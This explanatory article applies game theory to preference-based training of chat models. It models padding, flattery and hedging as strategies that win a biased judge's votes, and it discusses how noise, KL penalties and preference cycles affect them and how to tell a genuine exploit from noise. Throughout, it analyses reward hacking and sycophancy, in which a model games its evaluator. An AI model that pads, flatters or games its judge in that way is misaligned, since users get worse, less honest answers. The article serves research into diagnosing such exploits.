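# Length, flattery and hedging as equilibrium strategies in pairwise preference games

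## What is a pairwise preference game, and what is an exploit of its judge?

Developers usually finish training a chat model with comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training makes answers like the winner more likely. The judge may be a person or a model that stands in for people. A pairwise preference game describes this process mathematically. Two players each submit an answer, and each player's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its answer. Language models are known to pad their answers, flatter their users and avoid committing themselves. These habits may be accidents of training or the natural result of competing to be picked by a judge, and game theory gives the second possibility an exact meaning.

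### From one vote to a game

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a bias toward length with two answers to the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One reads, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The other makes the same three points in four times as many words, adding mentions of jogging, cycling and cortisol. A judge reads both answers and votes for one.

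A single vote is weak evidence of what a judge prefers, because another rater, or the same language model asked again, might choose differently. The preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y′ for prompt x. Over many votes, the share that goes to y approaches this probability. One of the two answers must win, so P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to 1, and an answer compared with an identical copy of itself wins half the time.

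A language model does not have one fixed answer to a prompt. It gives every possible answer some probability, and a model seen this way is a policy, usually written π. The payoff of π against a rival π′ is its average chance of winning:

P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts x drawn from a fixed source, with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

Suppose the judge prefers the long exercise answer to the short one 60% of the time (an invented figure). Policy A always gives the short answer, and policy B gives each answer half the time. A wins with probability 0.5 when B gives the short answer and 0.4 when B gives the long one, so A's payoff is 0.45 and B's is 0.55. The payoffs add up to 1 whatever the policies are, which makes this a constant-sum game, where one player gains only what the other loses.

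A best response to an opponent is a policy whose payoff against that opponent is at least as high as any other policy's. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In the illustration, always giving the long answer is a best response to A, to B and to itself, so two players who always give the long answer are in equilibrium. Further conditions apply with real judges and real training.

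An equilibrium policy in this game wins at least half the time against every rival because the game is symmetric. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the second player can hold the first to v, and so can guarantee itself 1 − v. Both players face the same judge and choose from the same answers, so their guarantees must be equal, which makes v one half. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) called a policy with this guarantee a "von Neumann winner". They studied systems that learn from relative feedback, such as a search engine that shows two rankings and observes which one users favour. They wanted a notion of "best" that always exists, and a von Neumann winner always does if the policy may randomise.

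Two copies of the same policy each win exactly half the time because the payoffs add up to 1. This is true whether the policy's answers are excellent or padded, so an even score in self-play (training a policy against answers from itself or its earlier versions) carries no information about quality. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) trained a summarising model by self-play. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, it won 98.3% of comparisons with its starting model, but it necessarily scored 50% against a copy of itself.

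### Why a single score was not enough

The older and still common approach has no second player. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between scores:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The logistic function σ turns a lead of zero into a 50% chance and a lead of 1 into about 73%. Developers fit the scores to human votes to produce a reward model, then train the policy to earn a high score from it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

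Scores put answers in a line from best to worst, and votes do not always allow that. Suppose three raters look at answers A, B and C. The first ranks them C, A, B; the second B, C, A; the third A, B, C. Each rater is perfectly consistent. Yet A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. A score would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The example is in Munos and colleagues' appendix and is a version of Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, if no pair of answers ties, cycles are the only obstacle: some score reproduces the majority's choice on every pair exactly when the answers contain no cycle. (Matching the exact percentages, as Bradley-Terry requires, is harder.)

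The game has a solution even here. A policy that chooses among A, B and C with equal probability has exactly a 1/2 chance of winning against any of them. Against A, for instance, its chance is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. No policy that always gives the same answer can do this, because some other answer beats it.

The equilibrium can be a single answer even when some answers form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give a case in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, an answer that the judge prefers to every other answer more than half the time, and always giving it is the only equilibrium. They also proved that, without ties, an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one answer exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. So if a padded answer narrowly beats every other answer, both players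 always give it in equilibrium, even if the judge's preferences among the other answers form cycles.

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed replacing the score with a model that takes both answers as input and predicts the vote. They then look for the equilibrium of the game that this model defines. One motive was that preferences can form cycles, and another was how reward maximisation handles disagreement among raters. In one of their examples, three groups of raters of nearly equal size produce a cycle among three answers. If one group is slightly smaller than the other two, a Bradley-Terry reward gives one answer a slightly higher score, and the policy that maximises the reward gives that answer every time. If the same group is slightly larger, the policy always gives a different answer. The equilibrium differs only slightly between the two cases. By their formula,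 groups of 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% lead to a policy that gives the three answers 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time.

Others took up the idea quickly. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proved that training needs only one player. Two copies that start out identical and learn from mirrored results make the same update at every step, so the second copy is redundant. One can sample several answers from a single policy, have the judge compare them, and reward each answer by its share of wins. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar scheme to language models with seven and eight billion parameters, using a judge with only 0.4 billion. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys about a dozen such methods. None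 of the arguments above settles whether the game resists exploits better than a reward does.

### The judge and the starting point

This literature uses three kinds of judge: human raters, models trained on human votes, and general-purpose language models prompted to say which answer is better. The models trained on human votes are either reward models or preference models. A reward model scores each answer alone, so it cannot produce a cycle. Its highest-scoring answer beats all others, and the game has the same solution as plain reward maximisation, as Swamy and colleagues point out. A preference model reads the two answers together and can produce cycles, as can a prompted language model.

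Prompted judges do produce them, at rates that vary widely:

| Judge | Share of three-way comparisons that form a cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |

The first two rows are from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), which used general instructions and judges that are now old. The rest are from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. For GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were most frequent when the three competing models were about equally good, which is also the situation in self-play.

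Some of this is an artefact of the order in which the judge sees the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), cycles made up at most 1.7% of the triples whose verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped positions, though few triples met that condition. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether random error around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies of several models, and rejected that explanation in every case. The two results are compatible. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, random error around a single ranking would mean that A beats C at least 70% of the time. A judge that prefers A to C only 60% of the time doesn't fit that explanation, but its preferences don't form a cycle either, because A still beats C more often than not.

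So a cycle among any three answers is the exception, but training compares many more than three, and the chance of a cycle grows with the number of answers. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-14B compare batches of answers to 100 prompts. Larger batches frequently contained cycles and frequently had no Condorcet winner. Asking the judge about one checklist item at a time reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them.

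The other fixed element of the game is the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage of training. Most methods charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is a coefficient τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each answer than the reference did. If the reference pads 20% of its answers and the trained policy pads 80%, with nothing else changed, the divergence is about 0.83. At τ = 0.1 the shift costs 0.083, so it pays only if it raises the win rate by more than eight percentage points. (These numbers are again invented.)

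The penalty is used because a trained judge has learned from answers like those of the reference policy and tends to overrate unfamiliar ones. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy that maximised an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it.

In the game both players pay, and Munos and colleagues proved that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty also alters the guarantee. The equilibrium policy π* now gets at least half of the *penalised* payoff, which for the raw vote means only that

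P(π ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ · (KL(π) − KL(π*)),

where KL(·) is each policy's divergence from the reference. A rival that strays further from the reference than π* does may therefore beat it more than half the time.

Under the penalty, the policy with the highest average score can lose to another policy, even where Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues take three answers with scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that give the first answer twice as often as the second, a constraint that a strong penalty can roughly enforce. Mixing the first two answers earns the highest average score, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. But the third answer wins 50 of 99 votes against that mixture.

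### What counts as an exploit

The discussion so far covers only the judge's own preference. Training uses the judge's votes because they are meant to reflect what users want or which answer is more accurate. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes reward hacking as outputs that score highly "without being genuinely preferred". Defining this in the game requires two preference functions, one for the judge and one for the standard that the judge is meant to apply.

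An exploit is a feature that makes the judge more likely to prefer an answer without making the answer better by that standard. We can test for one by comparing an answer y with a version y⁺ that differs only in the feature. The feature is an exploit if, across prompts, the judge prefers y⁺ more than half the time while the standard does not favour it. Systematic errors, called judge bias, can create exploits, but random errors do not because they favour no feature and average out.

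Bharadwaj and colleagues ran almost this test. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature, then rewrite them back, so that both versions carried the same traces of rewriting. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote was the standard. Averaged over the five features they studied, the judges' choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

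A judge's strong preference for a feature is not enough to make that feature an exploit. The reward models in the study chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly liked the lists too, and disagreement was lowest there, at around 15%. Prompted language models chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time and people about 50%, which makes flattery an exploit of those models. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though they still disagreed with the human majority on a substantial share of individual pairs. Judged against what people choose, then, the reward models made many errors but had no clear extra tilt toward flattery. Judged on accuracy, both they and the people may have chosen it too often. Calling a feature an exploit therefore requires naming the standard, and for flattery the conclusion depends largely on which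 standard is used.

Four candidate exploits have drawn most of the attention. Length means adding words without adding useful content. Flattery, or sycophancy, means agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or the user's work deserve. Hedging means avoiding commitment, either by marking uncertainty in words or by staying vague and giving both sides. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular slot, first or second. It differs from the other three because a policy can make its answer longer or kinder but cannot choose its slot.

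## When is an exploit a stable best response, and when is it noise?

Padding, flattery and hedging usually make an answer worse. Padding buries the useful sentences, and flattery replaces criticism that the user needed. A policy can still gain votes from these strategies if the judge's bias toward them outweighs the loss of quality.

### When the bias outweighs the cost

Suppose a judge scores answers by their quality, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but adds a bonus b to any answer with a certain feature, and that the feature lowers the answer's quality by c on the same scale. The log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing) then equal the difference between the two answers' scores, including any bonus. An answer with the feature therefore beats the same answer without it with probability σ(b − c), where σ is the logistic function.

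With a bias of 0.8 and a quality cost of 0.4, this probability is σ(0.4), or 60%. (The figures here and in the worked examples below are invented.) A player's chances of winning are then:

| | Against a plain answer | Against an answer with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 50% | 40% |
| Answer with the exploit | 60% | 50% |

The exploit adds ten percentage points to a player's win rate whatever the opponent does, so it strictly dominates the plain answer, and the only equilibrium is for both players to use it. Each then wins half the time, as if neither had used it, but gives an answer that is 0.4 worse. An unbiased judge would prefer the plain answer 60% of the time. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that the user bears the whole loss. The players lose nothing because their payoffs always add up to 1.

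If the quality cost is 1.0, the exploit wins only σ(−0.2), or 45%, of comparisons with the plain answer, so the plain answer dominates. A model may still have the habit from earlier training, but dropping it wins more votes, so the exploit dies out. A feature with a fixed cost is therefore a stable best response exactly when b is greater than c.

Only the loss of quality that the judge notices affects the win rate. Suppose flattery lowers quality by 1.0 but the judge notices only half of that loss. The flattering answer then wins with probability σ(0.8 − 0.5), about 57%, so flattery is stable again. An exploit can survive because the judge likes the feature or because the judge overlooks the harm, and both have the same effect on the equilibrium.

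Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use economics to reach a related condition. In their model, a single agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They argue that the agent will neglect the uncovered dimensions under any training method, which would make padding and sycophancy structural problems rather than correctable bugs. "Equilibrium" in their title means the agent's best plan, since the model has no second player.

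Wang and Huang's result guarantees some distortion but no particular exploit. The direction of the distortion depends on how heavily the evaluator weights each dimension compared with how much the developer values it. Because effort is limited, the agent may not overdo every dimension that the evaluator overweights, so Wang and Huang's conclusion that it does is too strong. If the evaluator overweights politeness slightly and length heavily, the agent can shift effort from politeness to length. Wang and Huang leave empirical tests to future work, and the weights, like b and c, need to be measured for each judge.

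### How much padding is best

Padding comes in degrees. Let l be the amount of it, in units of perhaps fifty words. The judge's bonus is b·l, and the quality cost is c·l²/2, so the first superfluous sentence does little harm and each further one does more. The net effect on the answer's score is

u(l) = b·l − c·l²/2,

and the answer beats an otherwise identical rival with padding l′ with probability σ(u(l) − u(l′)). Because σ always increases, the best choice is the l that makes u(l) largest, and l′ plays no part in it. Setting the slope, b − c·l, to zero gives

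l* = b/c.

With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the best response is five units of padding whatever the opponent does. The net score is 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, and the judge prefers the padded answer to the unpadded one 78% of the time. An unbiased judge, who counts only the quality loss of 1.25, prefers it 22% of the time. This symmetry holds for any b and c because the judge's net gain and the quality loss both equal b²/(2c) at the optimum.

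In this model, a player stops at five units of padding even if the opponent writes ten, and an answer with ten units would only tie with one that has none. The two players therefore don't drive each other to ever longer answers.

A small bias has no effect on a feature that lowers quality by a fixed amount, but any positive bias produces some padding, because the first few words barely lower quality. Halving the bias b to 0.25 halves the padding and cuts the quality loss to a quarter of its previous size. An unbiased judge would then choose the padded answer 42% of the time.

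All this assumes that each answer has its own score, so that the game has the same solution as reward maximisation. A judge that reads two answers side by side might instead prefer a somewhat padded answer to a terse one, but a terse one to a heavily padded one. If five units of padding beat none, ten beat five, and none beats ten, there is no single best amount.

### What noise changes and what it leaves alone

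Votes also contain plain errors. Suppose 20% of them flip at random, whatever the answers are. A win rate of P becomes

0.8·P + 0.2·(1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.6·P,

so 60% turns into 56%, 45% turns into 47%, and 50% stays where it was. Every margin above or below one half shrinks by the same factor. The options of a player therefore keep their order against any opponent, best responses remain best responses, and the equilibrium does not move. Collecting more votes won't bring back the original 60%. It gives a sharper estimate of 56%, which lies on the same side of one half.

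Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove something more general. They pass the preference probabilities through a function Ψ before the game begins and ask which properties survive. One is Condorcet consistency: whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the solution is always to give that answer. If no two answers tie, this holds exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

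An answer that beats every rival still wins in equilibrium when a learned judge's percentages are badly wrong, as long as the judge puts every majority on the correct side and rates an answer at 50% against itself. Flipping 20% of votes at random, which turns a true win rate t into 0.2 + 0.6t, also meets these conditions. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that the game is robust. But it also means that a padded answer that beats every rival will keep winning in equilibrium at any flip rate below one half.

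Reward models show a similar tolerance for random labels in their training data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models with increasing proportions of random labels. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 72% with three quarters random, and 53%, about chance, with all of them random. Accuracy fell more on difficult chat and reasoning questions, where the margins are probably thinner.

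Noise increases the number of votes needed to detect a preference. At a threshold of two standard errors, it takes about 100 votes to tell a 60% preference from an even split, and about 280 for a 56% preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are noisy. If these were all random flips, a 60% preference would appear as 52%, and detecting it would take about 2,000 votes. This calculation assumes that labels flip at the same rate on every prompt, which is an idealisation, since the same paper finds more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

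The tolerance also reaches its limit when an answer leads by so little that a small error in the estimated preferences reverses the order. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call this "fragile consensus" in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. A true preference of 51%, for example, comes out below 50% in about a quarter of all samples of 1,000 votes. A judge that learns from such a sample will consistently favour the wrong answer, and self-play will exploit that error as it would any other. The noise in the votes has then become a bias in the judge, but unlike a bias that raters share, it could reverse in a judge trained on another sample.

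Errors that share a direction don't cancel out, however many votes are averaged. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers how stressful working conditions might affect raters. The effects are ordinary noise if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but not if stress persistently pushes votes in one direction. Suppose 70% of the votes come from calm raters, who choose the flattering answer 48% of the time, and 30% come from stressed raters, who choose it 70% of the time. The flattering answer then wins 54.6% of the votes overall, although it would lose among calm raters alone.

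Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have not measured such an effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that some annotator inconsistencies are systematic, but allows that they may be uncommon in real datasets.

A correction that assumes random errors can plausibly do harm when the errors have a direction. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on recorded votes without a separate reward model, and Dr.DPO, a variant that explicitly models noise. The experimenters flipped some votes either at random or according to the lengths of the answers, so as to favour shorter ones. When the flips depended on length and made up 20% or more of the votes, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The model was small, with 2.8 billion parameters.

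### How far the exploit spreads under the penalty

Without a penalty, a dominant exploit takes over completely. With the KL penalty, the equilibrium policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ),

where π_ref is the reference policy, P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from the equilibrium policy itself, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula follows from the definition of equilibrium. Against any fixed opponent, the policy with the best balance of win rate and penalty is the reference, with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its win rate over τ. In equilibrium the opponent is the same policy, so π appears on both sides. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies this solution with an older idea from economics, the quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always.

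With only two answers, plain and exploitative, the formula becomes simple. If the exploit beats the plain answer by a margin m over one half, its win rate against any mixture of the two is also higher by m. Hence

odds of the exploit = odds in the reference × exp(m/τ).

Suppose the reference uses the exploit 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. With a 60% win rate and τ = 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the exploit reaches 45%. If 20% of the votes flip at random, the margin falls from 0.10 to 0.06, the factor is only 3.3, and the exploit reaches 27%. Other penalties give these shares:

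| τ | Exploit's share without noise | Exploit's share with 20% of votes flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 69% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Noise changes how far the exploit spreads but not its direction. Flipping each vote with the same probability has exactly the same effect as a larger penalty τ. With 20% of the votes flipped, τ = 0.05 gives the same equilibrium as τ = 0.083 without noise.

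The penalty also stops features that lose more often than they win from disappearing. At τ = 0.05, the probability of an exploit with a 45% win rate falls from 10% to about 4% and stays there. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that every equilibrium of the penalised game gives nonzero probability to exactly the answers that have nonzero probability under the reference. A little padding in a trained model is therefore not evidence that padding is a best response. Comparing the trained model's padding with the reference's is more informative.

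The same formula limits how common a rare exploit becomes. If the exploit appears in one in a million of the reference policy's answers, a 60% win rate at τ = 0.05 raises that to about seven in a million. The equilibrium favours the exploit, but it still almost never appears. Whether a feature becomes common depends on its margin, the penalty and how often it appeared in the reference policy.

The same value of τ has different effects in the game and in ordinary reward maximisation. A reward maximiser's policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), where r is the score. In the example, the exploit leads by 0.4 in score but only by 0.1 in win rate. At τ = 0.05, the reward maximiser would use the exploit 99.7% of the time, compared with 45% in the game. Raising the reward maximiser's τ to 0.2 removes the difference. An experiment that used the same τ for both methods could therefore make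 the game look much more resistant to exploits than it is.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a result for a very strong penalty, when the policy has barely left the reference. The paper examines whether maximising a learned reward makes a policy endorse the user's stated belief more often. This depends on the covariance between endorsement and reward among the reference policy's answers. To first order, endorsement becomes more common if endorsing answers have the higher average reward.

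A similar calculation works in the game, with win rates in place of rewards. The exploit's share should rise by about 0.1 × 0.9 × m/τ, or 0.9 percentage points for τ = 1, which matches the first row of the table. But answers with the feature can have a higher average win rate for unrelated reasons. If the reference's better-written answers also tend to be agreeable, agreement will spread along with good writing even though agreement itself doesn't affect the judge's choices.

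### When no answer beats all the others

So far, one option has always been best. Liu and colleagues show that if there is no Condorcet winner to receive all the probability, the equilibrium mixes at least three answers, assuming no ties and a penalty close to zero.

Every set of answers has a Smith set, the smallest group in which every member beats every answer outside the group. An equilibrium policy uses only answers from the Smith set, a property Shi and colleagues call Smith consistency. When the Smith set has a single member, that member is the Condorcet winner.

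A mixed equilibrium can still include exploits. Suppose three padded answers form a cycle and each beats every unpadded answer. The Smith set then contains only padded answers, so the equilibrium policy varies its wording but always pads.

Such cases may be common. Liu and colleagues consider a fixed panel of voters who each rank the answers independently and at random, with some answers more likely than others to come out on top. As the number of answers grows, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero. With three voters, it falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. Real judges don't rank answers independently and at random, so the rate is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a single padded text will seldom beat all others, even when padding as a trait always wins.

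In a cycle of three, each answer's weight in the mixture is proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, if a padded answer beats a concise one 60% of the time, a flattering answer beats the padded one 55% of the time, and the concise answer beats the flattering one 65% of the time, the margins over one half are 10, 5 and 15 percentage points.

| Answer | Margin between the other two | Share in equilibrium |
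|---|---|---|
| Concise | 5 (flattering over padded) | 17% |
| Padded | 15 (concise over flattering) | 50% |
| Flattering | 10 (padded over concise) | 33% |

The concise answer is compared with the padded answer half of the time, losing 10 points, and with the flattering answer a third of the time, gaining 15 points. The two cancel, so it wins exactly half of its comparisons with the mixture, as do the other two answers. The same rule applies to the example of Munos and colleagues, which has three groups of raters.

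Under this formula, a stronger bias towards padding can lead to less padding. If the judge's preference for the padded answer over the concise one grows from 60% to 70%, the padded answer's share falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the flattering answer's share rises from 33% to 50%. This happens because flattery beats padding, and padding now beats concise answers more often. Within a cycle, the size of a bias is therefore a poor guide to how often the exploit will appear.

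Uniform noise leaves these shares unchanged because it shrinks all three margins by the same factor, but uneven noise changes them. If raters find it especially hard to compare the concise and flattering answers, and flip 40% of those votes, that margin drops from 15 points to 3. The equilibrium becomes 28% concise, 17% padded and 56% flattering, a large shift even though the errors favour no feature. The claim that noise leaves the equilibrium unchanged is therefore safest for a Condorcet winner, which needs only to keep its majorities, and weaker for mixtures, which depend on the exact margins.

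Being in the Smith set does not guarantee an answer a share of the equilibrium either. Liu and colleagues give a cycle of four answers in which the equilibrium uses three equally often and never uses the fourth. The fourth beats one of the three with two thirds of the vote but loses to the other two by the same margin, so it wins only four in nine comparisons against the equilibrium mix.

Smith consistency can also fail. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a continuous Ψ, it requires the judge's two probabilities for a pair, P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y), to add up to 1 if the judge rates every answer at 50% against itself. Several preference models in use do not guarantee this. For example, a judge might compare three answers that form a cycle, giving 55% to the stronger answer of each pair but only 30% to the weaker one when the order is swapped. With identical answers at 50%, each answer in the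 cycle scores 45% on average against an even mixture of the three. A fourth answer that gets 48% against each of them scores higher. The first player's solution is then to give the fourth answer every time, although it loses to all the others.

The penalty also weakens these results. The Condorcet winner in the earlier case took 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote against its three rivals. At τ = 0.05, with a reference that gives all four answers equal probability, the penalised solution plays it only 33% of the time. An exploit that wins by such small margins may therefore be the unique solution of the unpenalised game but barely show in a trained model.

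### Telling an equilibrium from noise

If a trained model pads more than its reference did, the extra padding could be an equilibrium strategy or an effect of noise. Which it is is partly an empirical question, and four observations are relevant to it.

Developers can check whether an exploit is noise by repeating the training with different random seeds. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, so every run that approaches it should end up on the same side of the reference. By chance alone, a run would be as likely to shorten its answers as to lengthen them, and eight runs would all lengthen them only once in 256 times.

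The judge has to vary between runs too. Eight runs against a single trained judge may agree only because they share the sampling error from that judge's training votes. Training a separate judge on fresh votes for each run avoids this. Agreement still would not distinguish an exploit from an improvement, because real quality also moves every run in the same direction. Disagreement is hard to interpret as well, since a run may have stopped far from equilibrium.

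A favoured feature should become more common as the pressure for votes increases. In the two-answer case, the predicted log-odds of the exploit rise linearly with 1/τ as τ falls, and the slope is the exploit's margin.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of reward rising faster than quality. A model that answers questions about charts received a reward only for the format of its answers. The reward grew 4.7-fold, but accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer itself, accuracy rose more than four times as much per unit of reward. The experiment used reward maximisation, not self-play, so it supports the general mechanism but provides little evidence about a game between two policies.

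The gap between score and quality can grow even when the judge has no consistent bias. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses best-of-n selection, in which a system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if the scoring errors average zero, the judge tends to overrate the chosen answer, and more so as n grows. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the answers are equally good, the best of 10 is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average and the best of 100 by about 2.5. Even if the scores were random numbers, the chosen answer would score higher than a single fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for n = 100.

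Tracking a feature such as length is better than tracking the score, because errors unrelated to length inflate the score without making the answers steadily longer. Even a steady increase in length may not be an exploit if the longer answers in the reference happened to be better in other ways. Comparing pairs that differ only in length would settle that.

One can test whether an exploit is stable by adding a few answers of another kind after training has settled and seeing whether they spread. In the example with a bias of 0.8 toward padding and a penalty of 0.4 for it, if 95% of the answers are padded and 5% are plain, a plain answer wins 40.5% of its comparisons with this pool and a padded one wins 50.5%, so plain answers die out again. If the penalty were 1.0 and the model had come to pad by accident, plain answers would win almost 55% and spread. The test is therefore a good way to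 expose a habit that training has merely failed to remove.

A test of stability should compare rival strategies with the trained model, because a high win rate over the reference does not show that nothing beats the trained model. If training penalizes distance from the reference, the comparison should also include each rival's penalty. In a mixed equilibrium, the test is of little use for answers already in the mixture, since each wins exactly half the time against the mixture. The test can rule out only the rivals that someone tried. A model that gives excellent answers will also pass, so passing is evidence of stability and not of an exploit.

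The most direct way to tell whether an exploit is a best response or noise is to remove the judge's bias and retrain. In the example, removing the bonus of 0.8 while keeping the quality cost of 0.4 lowers the exploit's win rate from 60% to 40%. At τ = 0.05, its equilibrium share drops from 45% to 1.5%, well below the 10% in the reference. If the extra padding had come from random errors, removing a bias towards length would make no systematic difference. The penalised game has one equilibrium, so retraining should reach it from either the reference or the padded model. If the two runs end in different places, at least one has not converged.

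The length correction is the weak point, because long answers sometimes contain more useful material, and penalising every extra word removes the credit they deserve along with the bias. If padding then disappears, the experiment has shown that votes for length were sustaining it. Whether the extra length was worth having depends on the standard the judge is meant to apply.

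## How does training find an exploit, and which one comes first?

The equilibrium is where self-play would settle if it ran long enough. Real training moves toward it in steps, the model learns only from the answers it happens to sample, and training often stops early. So the exploits a trained model has also depend on where it started and how long it trained.

### One round of self-play

Self-Play Preference Optimization, the method of Wu and colleagues, works in rounds. In each round the judge compares several answers from the current policy, and each answer's share of wins estimates its win rate. Training then shifts probability towards the winners:

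π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t | x)),

where t counts rounds and η sets the step size. This is a multiplicative-weights update, since each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate. The next round starts with fresh answers from the new policy.

Suppose the policy writes three plain answers and one padded one, and the judge prefers padded to plain 60% of the time. (The numbers here and in the illustrations below are invented.) If an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the padded answer wins 57.5% of the time and each plain answer 47.5%. With η = 1, the training target is about 1.08 times the current probability for the padded answer and about 0.98 times for each plain one. The probability of an answer that wins exactly 50% of the time would stay the same.

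These small changes compound. If every answer is either plain or padded, the odds of padding after t rounds are the starting odds times exp(η·m·t), where m is padding's win rate against plain answers minus one half, here 0.1. Padding rises from 10% of answers to 50% in 22 rounds and to 90% in 44. In this case, stopping after t rounds gives the same share of padded answers as the equilibrium under a KL penalty with τ = 1/(ηt). For example, padding makes up 45% of answers after 20 rounds, which is also its equilibrium share at τ = 0.05.

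Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds of this procedure approaches the equilibrium. Developers usually keep the last policy, which can differ from the average when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier cycle, padded beats concise, flattering beats padded and concise beats flattering. If a model starts out mostly concise, padding spreads first. Once padded answers are more than three times as common as concise ones, flattering answers win more than half their comparisons. Concise answers recover when flattery has become common enough, and the cycle continues, so the last policy depends on when training stops.

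### Growth above the average

With very small steps, the update turns into the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

dp_i/dt = p_i · (f_i − f̄).

Here p_i is the share of behaviour i, f_i is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness. In the pairwise game, fitness is the win rate against the current policy, and the average is always one half. So a behaviour's share grows exactly when it wins more than half of its comparisons with the current policy, whether or not it makes answers better.

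In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a similar equation for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. They point out that a behaviour with zero probability at the start stays at zero, since there is nothing to reinforce.

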